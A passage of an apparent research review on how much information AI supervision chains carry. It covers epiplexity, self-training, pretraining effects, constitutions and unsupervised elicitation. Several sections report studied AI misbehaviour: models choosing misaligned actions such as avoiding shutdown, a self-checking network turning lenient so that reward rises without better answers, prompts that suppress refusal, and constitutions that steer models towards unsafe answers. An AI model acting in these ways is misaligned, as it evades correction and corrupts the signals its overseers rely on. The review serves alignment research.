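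In general, they define accessible information as the most Shannon information about the unknown that any procedure within a computing budget can put into its output. A bigger budget never lowers it, and it never exceeds the information in the observations and the learner's background knowledge combined. The definition counts only outputs of a relevant kind, such as a prediction or a decision. Without this restriction, a procedure could copy out a ciphertext and count as having accessed the whole message.

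Zenil and colleagues use this to distinguish two ways a system can keep learning. It can search further through the evidence it already has, which raises accessible information towards the ceiling, or it can make new observations, which can raise the ceiling itself.

### Epiplexity

Usable information is always about a chosen target. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead ask how much a learner with limited computation can learn from a dataset, whatever it later does with what it learns.

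They consider every program that can, within a time limit T, sample from a probability distribution over possible datasets and compute the probability of any given one. For a random dataset X, they pick the program P* that minimises

(length of P in bits) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, and the second term, evaluated at P*, is the data's time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure the learner can pick up, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to the learner. A string of fair coin flips has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes the uniform distribution. A repeating pattern has little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy.

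One of their theorems concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from true randomness. The theorem applies only if such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. If a generator turns k bits into n, the output's Shannon entropy is at most k, because the seed determines the whole output. For any polynomial-time observer, however, its time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε, where ε is the tiny advantage that the best feasible test has over guessing. For example, a seed of 256 bits could become a million bits that look entirely random. The output's epiplexity stays close to a small constant, which means that a fixed computation has produced a large amount of apparent information with essentially nothing in it to learn.

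Other computations do produce structure. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that updates in steps. One of 256 possible rules sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues took random starting rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the starting one. The starting row and the rule determine the final row, so its Shannon entropy conditional on them is always zero.

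- Rule 15 produces periodic patterns. The models learned it quickly, and the data had little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy.
- Rule 30 produces chaos. The models made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and there was no measurable epiplexity.
- Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide. The loss kept falling slowly as training went on, and epiplexity was high.

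Researchers can estimate how much structure a model absorbs from a dataset using its training runs. One method measures the area between the loss curve and its final level, so a long, steady improvement counts as a lot of absorbed structure. A more rigorous method usually gives an estimate several times lower, though the two mostly rank datasets similarly.

Epiplexity also depends on the computing budget, and a larger budget can reduce it. In another experiment with rule 54, a model that predicted the final row directly had to learn more and more about how the patterns behave. Past a certain amount of compute, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the measured epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because this model had learned the short rule and was running it.

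Finzi and colleagues' most striking example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its learning algorithm and the rules of chess are both short, so its weights contain very little information by Shannon's measure, or by the length of the shortest program that could produce them. But the weights take up megabytes, and they encode openings, tactics and judgments about positions that nobody could see just by reading the rules. Finzi and colleagues conclude that for any observer who can't run AlphaZero's algorithm for thousands of hours on specialised chips, a description of the algorithm is different from the result of running it.

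A model can even learn a method that the process behind its data never used. In one test, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of transition probabilities, and the model saw the table with some entries missing. The program only had to look up probabilities, but to predict well, the model also had to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. Its final loss indicated that it had learned to do both. A student model can therefore learn skills that its teacher did not need to produce the training data.

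Epiplexity does not measure whether any of this structure is relevant to a task, as Finzi and colleagues emphasise. They trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and the other with the board first. Putting the board first made prediction harder and gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the board-first models were clearly better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but about equally good at solving puzzles. In alignment, epiplexity could be a much worse guide to relevance. A large collection of essays on the case law of an invented moral code might have very high epiplexity and teach a model nothing about what people want.

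### Consequences of rules and facts about people

Chess is a favourable case because its rules determine who has won. Every fact about good play follows from those rules, so enough computation will find it. Whether the same is true of human values depends on how much of what we want to know follows from what people have already told us.

Computation can work out some of what people's stated principles imply. Suppose the members of a housing cooperative agree that no bylaw should disadvantage people who had no chance to vote on it. A model could work out which of their 400 bylaws break this principle better than the members could. But whether they would keep the principle after learning that it rules out their parking scheme is a fact about the members, and reasoning about the principle's text can't settle it if people who endorse the same text would react differently.

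*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proves an exact version of this in a paper on mathematics tutoring. The system sees a problem and a pupil's answer and has to work out which misconception, if any, the pupil holds. Sometimes two different ways of thinking give the same answer. For example, a pupil who gives 4 for 2² may have squared the number or doubled it. Let Z be the pupil's actual way of thinking, X₀ the problem, Y₀ the answer, and C a chain of reasoning that a fixed model writes using only these and independent randomness. Then

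I(Z; C | X₀, Y₀) = 0

However long the model reasons, its text adds no information about this pupil beyond what the problem and the answer contained. Asking the pupil for 3² would distinguish the two explanations, since one gives 9 and the other 6. The model might well still need to reason to notice that both explanations fit, or to choose a good follow-up question.

Preference data has the same structure. If two groups of raters would give identical ratings for different reasons, a judge model can reason at length about what the raters probably meant without identifying which group gave the ratings. It may have learned from human writing which reasons are more common, but its reasoning did not produce that information.

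What people would endorse on reflection is harder to classify. Reflection is arguably a computation that starts from a person's present beliefs and dispositions, so a detailed enough record of those would determine the result. I think this is partly right, and it means models could help anticipate where an argument will lead. But the record still has to come from people, and a few thousand choices between chatbot answers provide very little detail.

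### Sharpening

Self-training is the most direct test of how much computation alone can improve a language model. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* attributes the gains from self-training to hidden knowledge, and proposes that this knowledge might be in the model's ability to verify answers, which is often better than its ability to generate them. A model can easily compute the probability it assigns to a given answer, but finding the answer with the highest probability is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient method is known. "Sharpening" is any training that moves a model towards the answers it already rates most highly.

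Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next word at every step, can miss a model's most likely full answer. Suppose a model begins an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, three endings are equally likely, so each full answer has a probability of 20%. After B, one ending has a probability of 90%, so that full answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding starts with A and therefore produces one of the 20% answers.

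The simplest remedy is best-of-N sampling, where the model generates N full answers and keeps the one it gives the highest probability. With ten samples, the 36% answer appears 98.8% of the time. Training the model on the selected answers then removes the need to search. A second method is reinforcement learning, where the reward is the log probability that the original model gives an answer, with a penalty for moving away from that model. The ideal result is the original distribution with each probability raised to a power and rescaled. If the power is 2, the 36% answer rises to 52%, and greedy decoding will find any answer above 50%.

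In tests on seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding. Training on the selected answers also produced gains in some of these cases. Sharpening can help only if a model gives correct answers higher probability than incorrect ones, and one small model did so by a noticeable margin on competition mathematics.

The amount of search needed depends on coverage, the probability the original model gives its best answer. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand takes about a thousand samples to appear once. The paper proves that, for the hardest classes of models, any method that only draws samples and checks their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to the average of 1/π(y*|x), where y* is the best answer to prompt x and π is the original model. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this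 lower bound if the class of models has enough additional structure.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) also attributes these gains to computation and links them to findings that reinforcement learning for reasoning often concentrates probability on solutions the original model already supported.

All of this requires the model's own rating to track quality, and sharpening cannot repair a rating that does not. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how training can go wrong when one network both writes the answers and checks them. The checker starts out with the writer's biases. Since the two share parameters, the reward can rise through better answers or through a more lenient checker, and ordinary training does not favour better answers. The checker can end up approving nearly everything, which leaves the writer with nothing to learn from. Without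 measures to stabilise it, such training can make performance worse.

Weak models may not be able to check their own work well enough to improve. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested self-training on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A 4-billion-parameter model taught itself to do better on puzzles with two or three characters, but without the true answers it had difficulty generating the signals it needed to progress to puzzles with six to eight. A 1-billion-parameter model failed to improve when it revised its own work, and often turned correct solutions into wrong ones. The text of such a puzzle determines its solution, so the models had all the information they needed in Shannon's sense but could not extract it. There does not seem to be a fixed size below which models fail to improve themselves,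 since other researchers have reported self-improvement in models with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Where the processing function comes from

In a blog post, Lydia Nottingham objects that results like those of Xu and colleagues and of Pimentel and Cotterell don't account for where the processing function comes from. Someone had to choose or learn the function that makes the signal easier to use, and that choice can introduce information. A modern language model's function is learned from far more data than it then processes.

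The objection is correct about the counterexample that Pimentel and Cotterell use to show that their measure violates the data processing inequality. In it, Y is a random count with a true mean θ, and the chance that X equals 1 rises with Y − θ along an S-shaped curve. The agent knows all this except the value of θ. The processing step subtracts θ from Y. If Y is 12 and θ is 10, the agent receives 2 and correctly gives X = 1 a probability of 88%. Given only the raw 12, an agent that thought means of 10 and 14 equally likely would say 50%. The processed signal is more useful only because the function contains θ, which the agent did not know, so the gain comes from a side channel rather than from computation.

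Nottingham also argues, less convincingly, that brute-force decryption produces many candidate messages and that you need to know the language to recognise the real one. This is true of some ciphers when the key is secret. In the RSA example, however, the public key is known, so you can encrypt each candidate and check whether the result matches the ciphertext. You need to know how RSA works, but you don't need data about the language until you read the message.

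The parity example partly supports both sides. It assumed that the target was the parity of all 21 bits. Suppose instead that the target is the parity of an unknown subset of them, with all 2,097,152 subsets equally likely. The bits then carry almost no Shannon information about the target, because for nearly every input, half of the subsets give 1 and half give 0. An observer who already knows the rule can compute the target from the bits, but anyone else needs the rule as an additional input.

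That input may be small, though. Picking out one subset takes 21 bits, and a labelled example supplies at most one, so a learner needs at least 21 examples on average. If the labels are correct, about 23 random examples are enough. After that, the same function yields a full bit for every new case, and the learner doesn't have to learn it again.

Finzi and colleagues make the related criticism that usable information limits the computation needed to use a predictor but ignores the computation needed to find it. Under their own definition, a program must either store what it has learned, which makes it longer, or work it out within the time limit. Their AlphaZero example also shows that Nottingham goes too far in suggesting that every processing function takes a lot of data to learn. AlphaZero started from the rules and learned to evaluate positions using games it generated itself, so learning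 the function took computation but almost no outside data.

To separate the gains from computation from the gains from added information, we can count background knowledge as an input, as Zenil and colleagues do. Let B be everything that went into learning the function. B then acts like the outside signal W in Li and colleagues' bound, and raises the bound by whatever information it adds about the target beyond X. If B consists of the rules of arithmetic, an ideal observer already has it, so the gain is purely computational. A language model's B includes an enormous amount of writing by and about people. When an AI judge turns messy human ratings into labels that a student can learn from, part of the gain may come from computation and part from what the judge had already read about human preferences. We can't separate the two using the student's score alone.

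## Pretraining text as a second source of human information

Pretraining is the most important side channel in a supervision chain. Before a student is trained on any labels, it has learned to predict much of what people have written, including moral arguments, product reviews and complaints about bad advice. The AI judge that writes the labels has usually learned to do this too.

### A bound with two sources

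Let P be the pretraining corpus, L the labels that reach the student from its supervisor, and Θ the trained student. Training computes Θ from P, L and some randomness that has nothing to do with the target V. The sequence V → L → Θ is therefore not a Markov chain, because Θ can reveal things about V that came from P. But V → (P, L) → Θ is a Markov chain, so the data processing inequality applies to the pair:

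I(V;Θ) ≤ I(V;P,L) = I(V;P) + I(V;L|P)

This is Li and colleagues' bound for a link with an outside signal, with the corpus counted first. The first term is the information the corpus provides about the target, and the second is what the labels add to that information, so the labels alone no longer set the limit.

Suppose two answers are equally likely to be the better one. The labels are wrong about which is better 10% of the time, the best guess from the corpus is wrong 20% of the time, and the errors are independent. The labels alone carry 0.531 bits about which answer is better, the corpus alone carries 0.278, and the two together carry 0.636. The labels add only 0.358 bits to the corpus, because the corpus already contains some of the same information.

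After ten such links instead of one, the labels carry 0.008 bits, and a student with nothing else would be close to guessing. A student with the corpus still has at least 0.278 bits available. If every model in the chain learned from the same corpus, then once P is known, each link's labels depend on V only through the labels before them. I(V;L|P) therefore cannot rise along the chain, and it will usually shrink if the links are noisy. A long chain thus loses the information that only the raters supplied, while the information in the corpus stays available at every link.

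Labels can also provide more information with the corpus than without it. Suppose a library holds 1,024 codes of conduct, shelved in random order, and a slip of paper gives the shelf number of the code a community has chosen. The slip alone reveals nothing about the code's content, and the library alone doesn't reveal which code the community chose, but together they supply the 10 bits needed to identify it. A short instruction works similarly when it picks out something a pretrained model has already learned.

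### Weights and corpus

A pretrained model keeps only its weights, W, which training computed from the corpus, P, so I(V;W) ≤ I(V;P). This limit matters when training continues for several rounds. If a developer keeps fine-tuning one model, each round starts from the weights the last round left, and any information about V that a round overwrites is lost unless the labels or other data restore it. If the developer instead pretrains each new student on the saved corpus, every student starts with access to all of I(V;P).

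How much of pretraining survives later training is an empirical question. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training text differed only in what it contained about AI. Each model was trained on roughly 550 billion tokens. For two of them, the researchers added about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. Each test scenario offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. Only some of the scenarios had matching synthetic documents.

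| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model that had seen the stories of aligned AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Some effect of pretraining therefore remained after a fairly large amount of later training.

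Post-training made the best model slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to safety data that covered toxicity and misuse rather than deception or power-seeking. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI was better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Starting weights influence the final model, but a low or high score before post-training doesn't guarantee a similar score afterwards.

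They also found that adding the stories of aligned AI only during the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit. A developer who worries that a model has lost something may therefore be able to return to text late in training, using a small fraction of the compute needed to start over.

### The latent value hypothesis

Young offers the most developed explanation of why a model can improve by training on its own judgments. Young's latent value hypothesis holds that pretraining encodes human values in a model's internal representations, but that the model makes little use of them when it generates text. A constitution, a written list of principles, draws these values out when the model judges answers. Training on those judgments then connects the values to what the model writes.

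The two-source bound shows why this does not conflict with the data processing inequality. The judge computes its labels from its pretraining and the constitution, K. The labels can therefore add no more information about V to the corpus P than K does, and the limit is I(V;P) + I(V;K|P). The model may have started far below that limit, so it could improve without exceeding it. Young describes the system as one that no new information enters. This is slightly too strong, because people wrote the constitution and chose it over others, and it adds information about which part of the corpus to use.

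This differs from sharpening, where the difficulty is finding an answer that the model already rates highly. In Young's model, answers are generated and judged by different standards.

To make this precise, Young represents each pair of a prompt and an answer as a vector h, a list of numbers summarising the model's internal state. Three directions in this vector space matter:

- t is the direction of true safety. An answer's safety is the dot product t·h, plus noise for whatever the representation misses.
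- g is the direction that generation favours. The log probability of an answer is g·h plus a term that depends only on the prompt.
- c is the direction that the constitution selects. The judge prefers one answer to another with log odds equal to the difference in c·h.

Training on the judge's preferences, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, changes the generation direction from g to g + λc. A weaker penalty means a larger λ. For small λ, average safety changes by approximately

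λ · cᵀΣt

where Σ is the covariance of the representations under the original model. If the representations vary equally in all directions, the model improves exactly when c and t are less than 90° apart.

Young gives an example in two dimensions. True safety is t = (1, 0). Generation starts at g = (0.1, 0.995), almost at a right angle to t, so it barely favors safety. The constitution selects c = (0.95, 0.31). With λ = 1, the new generation direction is (1.05, 1.305), or about (0.63, 0.78) after scaling to length 1. Its match with true safety rises from 0.1 to 0.63, although the update used only numbers from the model and the constitution.

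Young's abstract adds the condition that the constitution must match true safety better than generation does, but the theorem doesn't need it. A model that already favours safe answers will favour them more after training on any positively correlated judge, at least for small λ. The gap between generation and judgment explains only why there is so much room to improve.

Young attributes the gap to the fact that generation has to predict all kinds of text, most of it unrelated to values. If a fraction η of the corpus concerns values, generation should match true safety by only about η, while a good constitution, which addresses values directly, should match it by nearly 1. This is plausible, but the proposition assumes the near-perfect match, and a sceptic would doubt it because a constitution meant to select harmless answers might select whatever merely sounds harmless.

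### The ceiling and what it assumes

A constitution cannot draw out values that the representation does not contain. Young measures how well the representation captures safety with encoding quality, ρ, the correlation between true safety and the part of it that the representation captures. If two answers have normally distributed scores, a perfect judge choosing between them gains σ/√π in average safety over a random pick, where σ is the standard deviation of safety. The best constitution gains ρ times as much. If ρ is 0.8, a judge using that constitution gets 80% of the perfect judge's gain and picks the safer answer about 80% of the time. More comparisons from the same judge do not raise ρ, though a larger judge might. Young cites an experiment in which replacing the largest of three AI judges with the middle one lowered alignment quality by 4%, and moving to the smallest lowered it by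 another 11%.

The proof covers choices between two answers, and Young extends it to whole policies only by appealing to "standard arguments". An appendix identifies another limit. Even if the representation encodes values perfectly, there may be no text that gets the model to judge by them.

The result doesn't depend much on linearity. If safety is a smooth but curved function of the representation, the model still improves for small λ whenever the judge's score and true safety are positively correlated across the original model's answers. The simple picture fails for values that have an optimal amount. If users want a moderately assertive assistant, for example, a constitution that prescribes more assertiveness will help a timid model and harm a pushy one, so no single direction is right for both.

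The theory depends much more on the assumption that a prompt finds a useful direction. Young takes this assumption from work showing that prompts and edits to a model's activations can steer its behaviour, but does not explain which text selects which direction. The theory therefore cannot predict from a constitution's wording whether it will help. The paper reports no new experiments, so the theory's support comes from how well it fits other people's results.

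### Constitutions that make a model worse

The same mathematics allows training to make a model less safe. In Young's example, changing only the constitution, so that it selects (−0.8, 0.6), moves the generation direction to about (−0.40, 0.92), and the model then prefers unsafe answers.

Young proves that harmful constitutions exist if the corpus contains antisocial material that the model encodes as a direction opposed to true safety, and if some prompt can select such a direction. Under these premises, the improvement formula gives a negative number. Both premises are likely to be true of any model trained on the open web, where people defend manipulation and cruelty as well as condemn them. But the theorem doesn't show how common harmful constitutions are or how easily someone could write one by accident.

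Accidents seem the more realistic danger, since only someone with access to the training process can install a constitution. Young suggests that principles such as being authentic or "not being preachy" might select a direction opposed to safety without anyone noticing. Reading a constitution is not enough to catch this, so it is sensible to train on it at small scale first and test the result.

With several values, a constitution can improve one and damage another. Young treats helpfulness and harmlessness as two directions separated by an angle θ. The directions that improve both values fill an angle of 180° − θ in the plane containing the two. That is 120° out of 360° when θ is 60°, and 60° when θ is 120°. Young concludes that most constitutions improve both values when θ is below 90°, but at most half of all directions in the plane do, and a third do when θ is 60°. People who write constitutions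 presumably do better than choosing directions at random, though the geometry can't tell us how much better.

With more than two values, improving them all at once may be impossible. This happens when a weighted sum of their directions is zero, with weights that are nonnegative and not all zero. The choice of constitution then determines whose values get lower priority, which is a moral question as much as a technical one.

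### The refusal direction

Young's most direct evidence that values come from pretraining is a finding about how chat models refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared each of 13 open chat models' average internal activations on harmful instructions with those on harmless ones. In every model, they found a direction between the two averages that controlled whether the model refused.

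They then checked whether safety training had created this direction. They ran four chat models and their base models, which had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions or refuse, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They measured how closely the activations aligned with each chat model's refusal direction. The base models showed nearly the same pattern as the chat models, with high similarity on harmful instructions and low similarity on harmless ones. Because base models do not refuse, Arditi and colleagues concluded that safety training had repurposed an existing representation.

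This is good evidence that base models separate harmful requests from harmless ones in a form usable even by a simple linear reader. But the harmful instructions were about things like break-ins and computer viruses, and the harmless ones were about things like memorial speeches and sleep. A model could tell them apart by topic, without representing anything as subtle as what people would endorse on reflection. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the meaning of the direction is unclear, and that it may represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

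Later work has found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals group together, apart from refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Steering along any of these directions still produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much. *Minionese* (2026) reviews two studies from 2025. One found families of directions that can control refusal. The other separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a manipulated prompt has stopped it from refusing.

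The separation inside the model between recognising harm and acting on it fits Young's hypothesis, and it also makes the refusal direction a poor proxy for t. Young conjectures that human values lie mostly in a few directions. Having a distinct direction for each kind of refusal doesn't confirm or refute this, because several of those kinds have little to do with values.

### Labels from the model itself

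A stronger test of what pretraining contains is to remove the human labels and see whether a base model can produce equally good ones. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this with an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. It looks for a set of labels that seem to follow from a single concept, as judged by the model. The score for a set of labels is

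α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α is an adjustable weight. A contradiction might be a claim that answer A beats answer B together with a claim that B beats A. Without this term, the algorithm can cheat by giving every example the same label, which is perfectly predictable.

The search starts with a few random labels, often eight. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck early, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. Developers can then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

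Wen and colleagues compared this with training on external labels. The table shows the percentage of test examples that Llama 3 models classified correctly.

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is a claim true or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
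| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The 65.5 comes from crowdworkers' labels, and the other figures in that column come from the benchmarks' correct answers. Human annotators scored only 60% on the blog posts, so people could not have supplied good labels, even though the information was in the posts and in what the model had learned from other text.

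The result for helpfulness and harmlessness is the most relevant to AI supervision, but it is weaker than it looks. Each human training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. The model's own labels therefore beat a noisy version of the human standard, and collecting four votes per training pair might have closed the gap. Still, a base model matched the human training labels without using any human verdicts.

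The researchers worried that the results were too good, so they repeated the experiments with the labels deleted from the data files, and a colleague replicated them with a different model and codebase. They also found that random label errors at the same rate led to worse performance than ICM's errors, so tolerance of bad labels does not explain the result. They could not rule out that the benchmarks' answers had appeared in Llama's pretraining text.

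Wen and colleagues tested the method's limits with a task designed to be unsolvable for it. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. ICM did no better than chance. The corpus contains a lot about what makes a poem good but nothing about this invented preference, so I(V;P) is zero and all the information has to come from labels. A few labels could be enough, as with the unknown parity rule, and so could a sentence of instruction.

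They then used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The base model labelled 5,000 comparisons for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and a reward model trained on these labels guided reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant using high-quality human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the unsupervised one scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from a reward model used in Anthropic's production systems, so they measure agreement with that model, not directly with people.

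All this is only loosely "without supervision", because someone wrote the words "helpful, harmless, and honest" and the pretraining text came from people. *Position*, the paper on image models, warns that researchers may credit a method with abilities that came from the pretrained model it started with. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They argue that the pretrained model already contains the supervision, which makes the whole process semi-supervised.

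Their theory also puts a price on missing pretraining knowledge. Let p be the probability that the pretrained model gives to a complete set of answers, and N the number of human labels. The guarantee on accuracy is the share of labelled examples the answers get right, minus a penalty:

√((−2 log₂ p + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

where δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. With p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a δ of 5% and 1,000 labels, the penalty is 0.32. If the pretrained model finds the right answers much more surprising, at p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the same penalty takes about 10,000 labels. Good pretraining therefore substitutes for human labels at a calculable rate, at least in the guarantee.

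Qiu and colleagues prove that the starting point with the best worst-case guarantee is the one closest to the process that generates the true answers, and they take a pretrained model to be the best available approximation of that process. This is reasonable when the true answers resemble what people write, but it is an extra assumption when the true answers are what people would endorse on reflection. The case with no labels rests on a conjecture, not on the theorem.

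### Moral judgments and the wrong concept

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral questions with four base models. On 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments, the models' own labels were at least 81% accurate, matching or beating those from prompted chat models. On ETHICS, a benchmark of moral scenarios, ICM raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian items. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian result to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The items themselves may also be part of the problem, since the example in the paper is to pick the more pleasant of two afternoons playing with a younger brother, which takes little moral reasoning.

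Alizadeh and colleagues also tested statements about human rights for 213 groups of people. Base models failed to affirm a group's rights 12% of the time, chat models 10%, and ICM labels 4%. When the wording changed from "have the right" to "should have the right", errors fell sharply for all models. They conclude that models have learned people's aspirations against bias. But some of the original "errors" may be accurate descriptions rather than expressions of prejudice. For example, one statement was that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, which is false as a description of how North Korea treats them.

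Coherence alone is not enough to identify which of these readings the user wanted. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested this problem with datasets that contain more than one coherent concept. One dataset contained political claims labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether each claim was true, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth. In another test, adding a note that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the solution's grammatical tense had little effect, probably because tense stands out less to the model.

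They did not run ICM itself, but one of their methods was a substitute that takes less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its earlier labels. In previous work, this substitute had produced labels of similar accuracy. The failure is still serious for unsupervised elicitation, because a developer who has no correct labels cannot see that the model has sorted claims by party.

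The methods were also overconfident about questions with no agreed answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as liberal and conservative policy positions. Ideally, a method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, but all of them scored the opinions about as confidently as the mathematics. A model could treat moral disagreements the same way, giving a contested question a firm label because one side fits its other labels better.

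### What else the corpus contains

The corpus holds good judgment alongside much else, and I(V;P) measures only what an ideal reader could work out about V, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will act on the right part. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31% after most text about AI was removed, although the removal cannot have increased the information about human wishes in the corpus, apart from whatever the researchers' choice of filter contributed. The model seems to have learned expectations about how AI systems behave, and those expectations affected its choices whether or not the corpus also contained enough to work out what people wanted.

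A corpus can describe a dozen conflicting moral codes in full without showing which one a given community would endorse. People have to supply that information, but a short message may be enough to identify one of the codes. The message gets longer if the community accepts parts of several codes and makes exceptions that nobody has written down.

Much of the text also records what people say, which may differ from what they would endorse on reflection. Norm Bank is explicitly a record of crowdworkers' opinions. The shorter ETHICS scenarios came from English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, and ETHICS excludes items on which annotators disagreed. High scores on such benchmarks show that a base model can reproduce conventional opinion on clear cases. A corpus from 1750 would have contained some Quaker arguments against slavery and a great deal of writing that took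 slavery for granted. A method that looks for the most coherent and predictable labels might well have returned the majority view, even though the corpus contained the material for a better judgment.

Young expects AI feedback to fail for norms that are newer than the corpus or too local to appear in it, and thinks human feedback should supply them while AI feedback handles the distinctions people often draw in writing. In the two-source bound, information about the newer and local norms belongs to I(V;L|P), the part that decays when models pass labels to one another.

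The corpus also contains machine-written text. Tice and colleagues used several language models to produce almost 15 million documents, about 11 billion tokens, for their two synthetic collections. Text that a model writes using only an earlier corpus adds no information about V beyond what that corpus contains. It can still change behaviour a great deal, as the fall from 45% to 9% shows. In that case, people had chosen the kind of conduct the documents would describe. Pretraining text used this way works like a set of labels, and it adds human judgment only to the extent that someone decided what it should teach.

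Adding machine-written text to a corpus leaves the human text in place, so an ideal reader who could tell the two apart would lose no information. A model may not be able to tell them apart, and a thousand confident paraphrases of one mistaken article can look like agreement among a thousand people. If machine-written text replaces human text, even an ideal reader loses information, unless a later generation of models is trained on the original documents.

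## How a student can outperform its supervisor

A student model often makes fewer mistakes than the model that labelled its training data, even when it has seen no other labels for the task. The best-known experiments on this are in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, who wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They had no such systems to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the system.

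### The original experiments

The researchers fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels and had it label a fresh set of examples, many of which it got wrong. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those weak labels. Then they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three scores:

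PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 means the student matches the ceiling, which may be far from perfect. The last student in the *Trust Functions* chain would have a PGR above 1, because it beat a model of its own size trained on correct answers.

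Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts:

- On 22 language datasets, covering things like ethics, common sense and sentiment, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half.
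- On chess puzzles, where the model has to predict the best move, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors. When supervisor and student were close in size, they could recover more than 40%.
- On the human preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

In chess, Burns and colleagues got a better final student by lengthening the chain. Instead of training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels, they put two models of intermediate size between them, each of which labelled data for the next. The student improved even though the information-loss argument suggests that extra links should do harm. However, each intermediate model brought its own pretraining, so this was not a pure chain. The same method helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward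 modelling.

Changing the training loss had a larger effect. The researchers added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the two models were close in size, training with the added term was slightly worse than ordinary training.

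The experiments may make the problem look easier than it is. The large model was pretrained on text by people who were good at these tasks, so the weak labels only had to bring out abilities it already had. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage, and point out that the text would contain no examples of superhuman abilities. They also suspect that a small model's mistakes are harder to imitate than human ones, because large models have learned a great deal about how people think.

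### Learning from how a weak model changed

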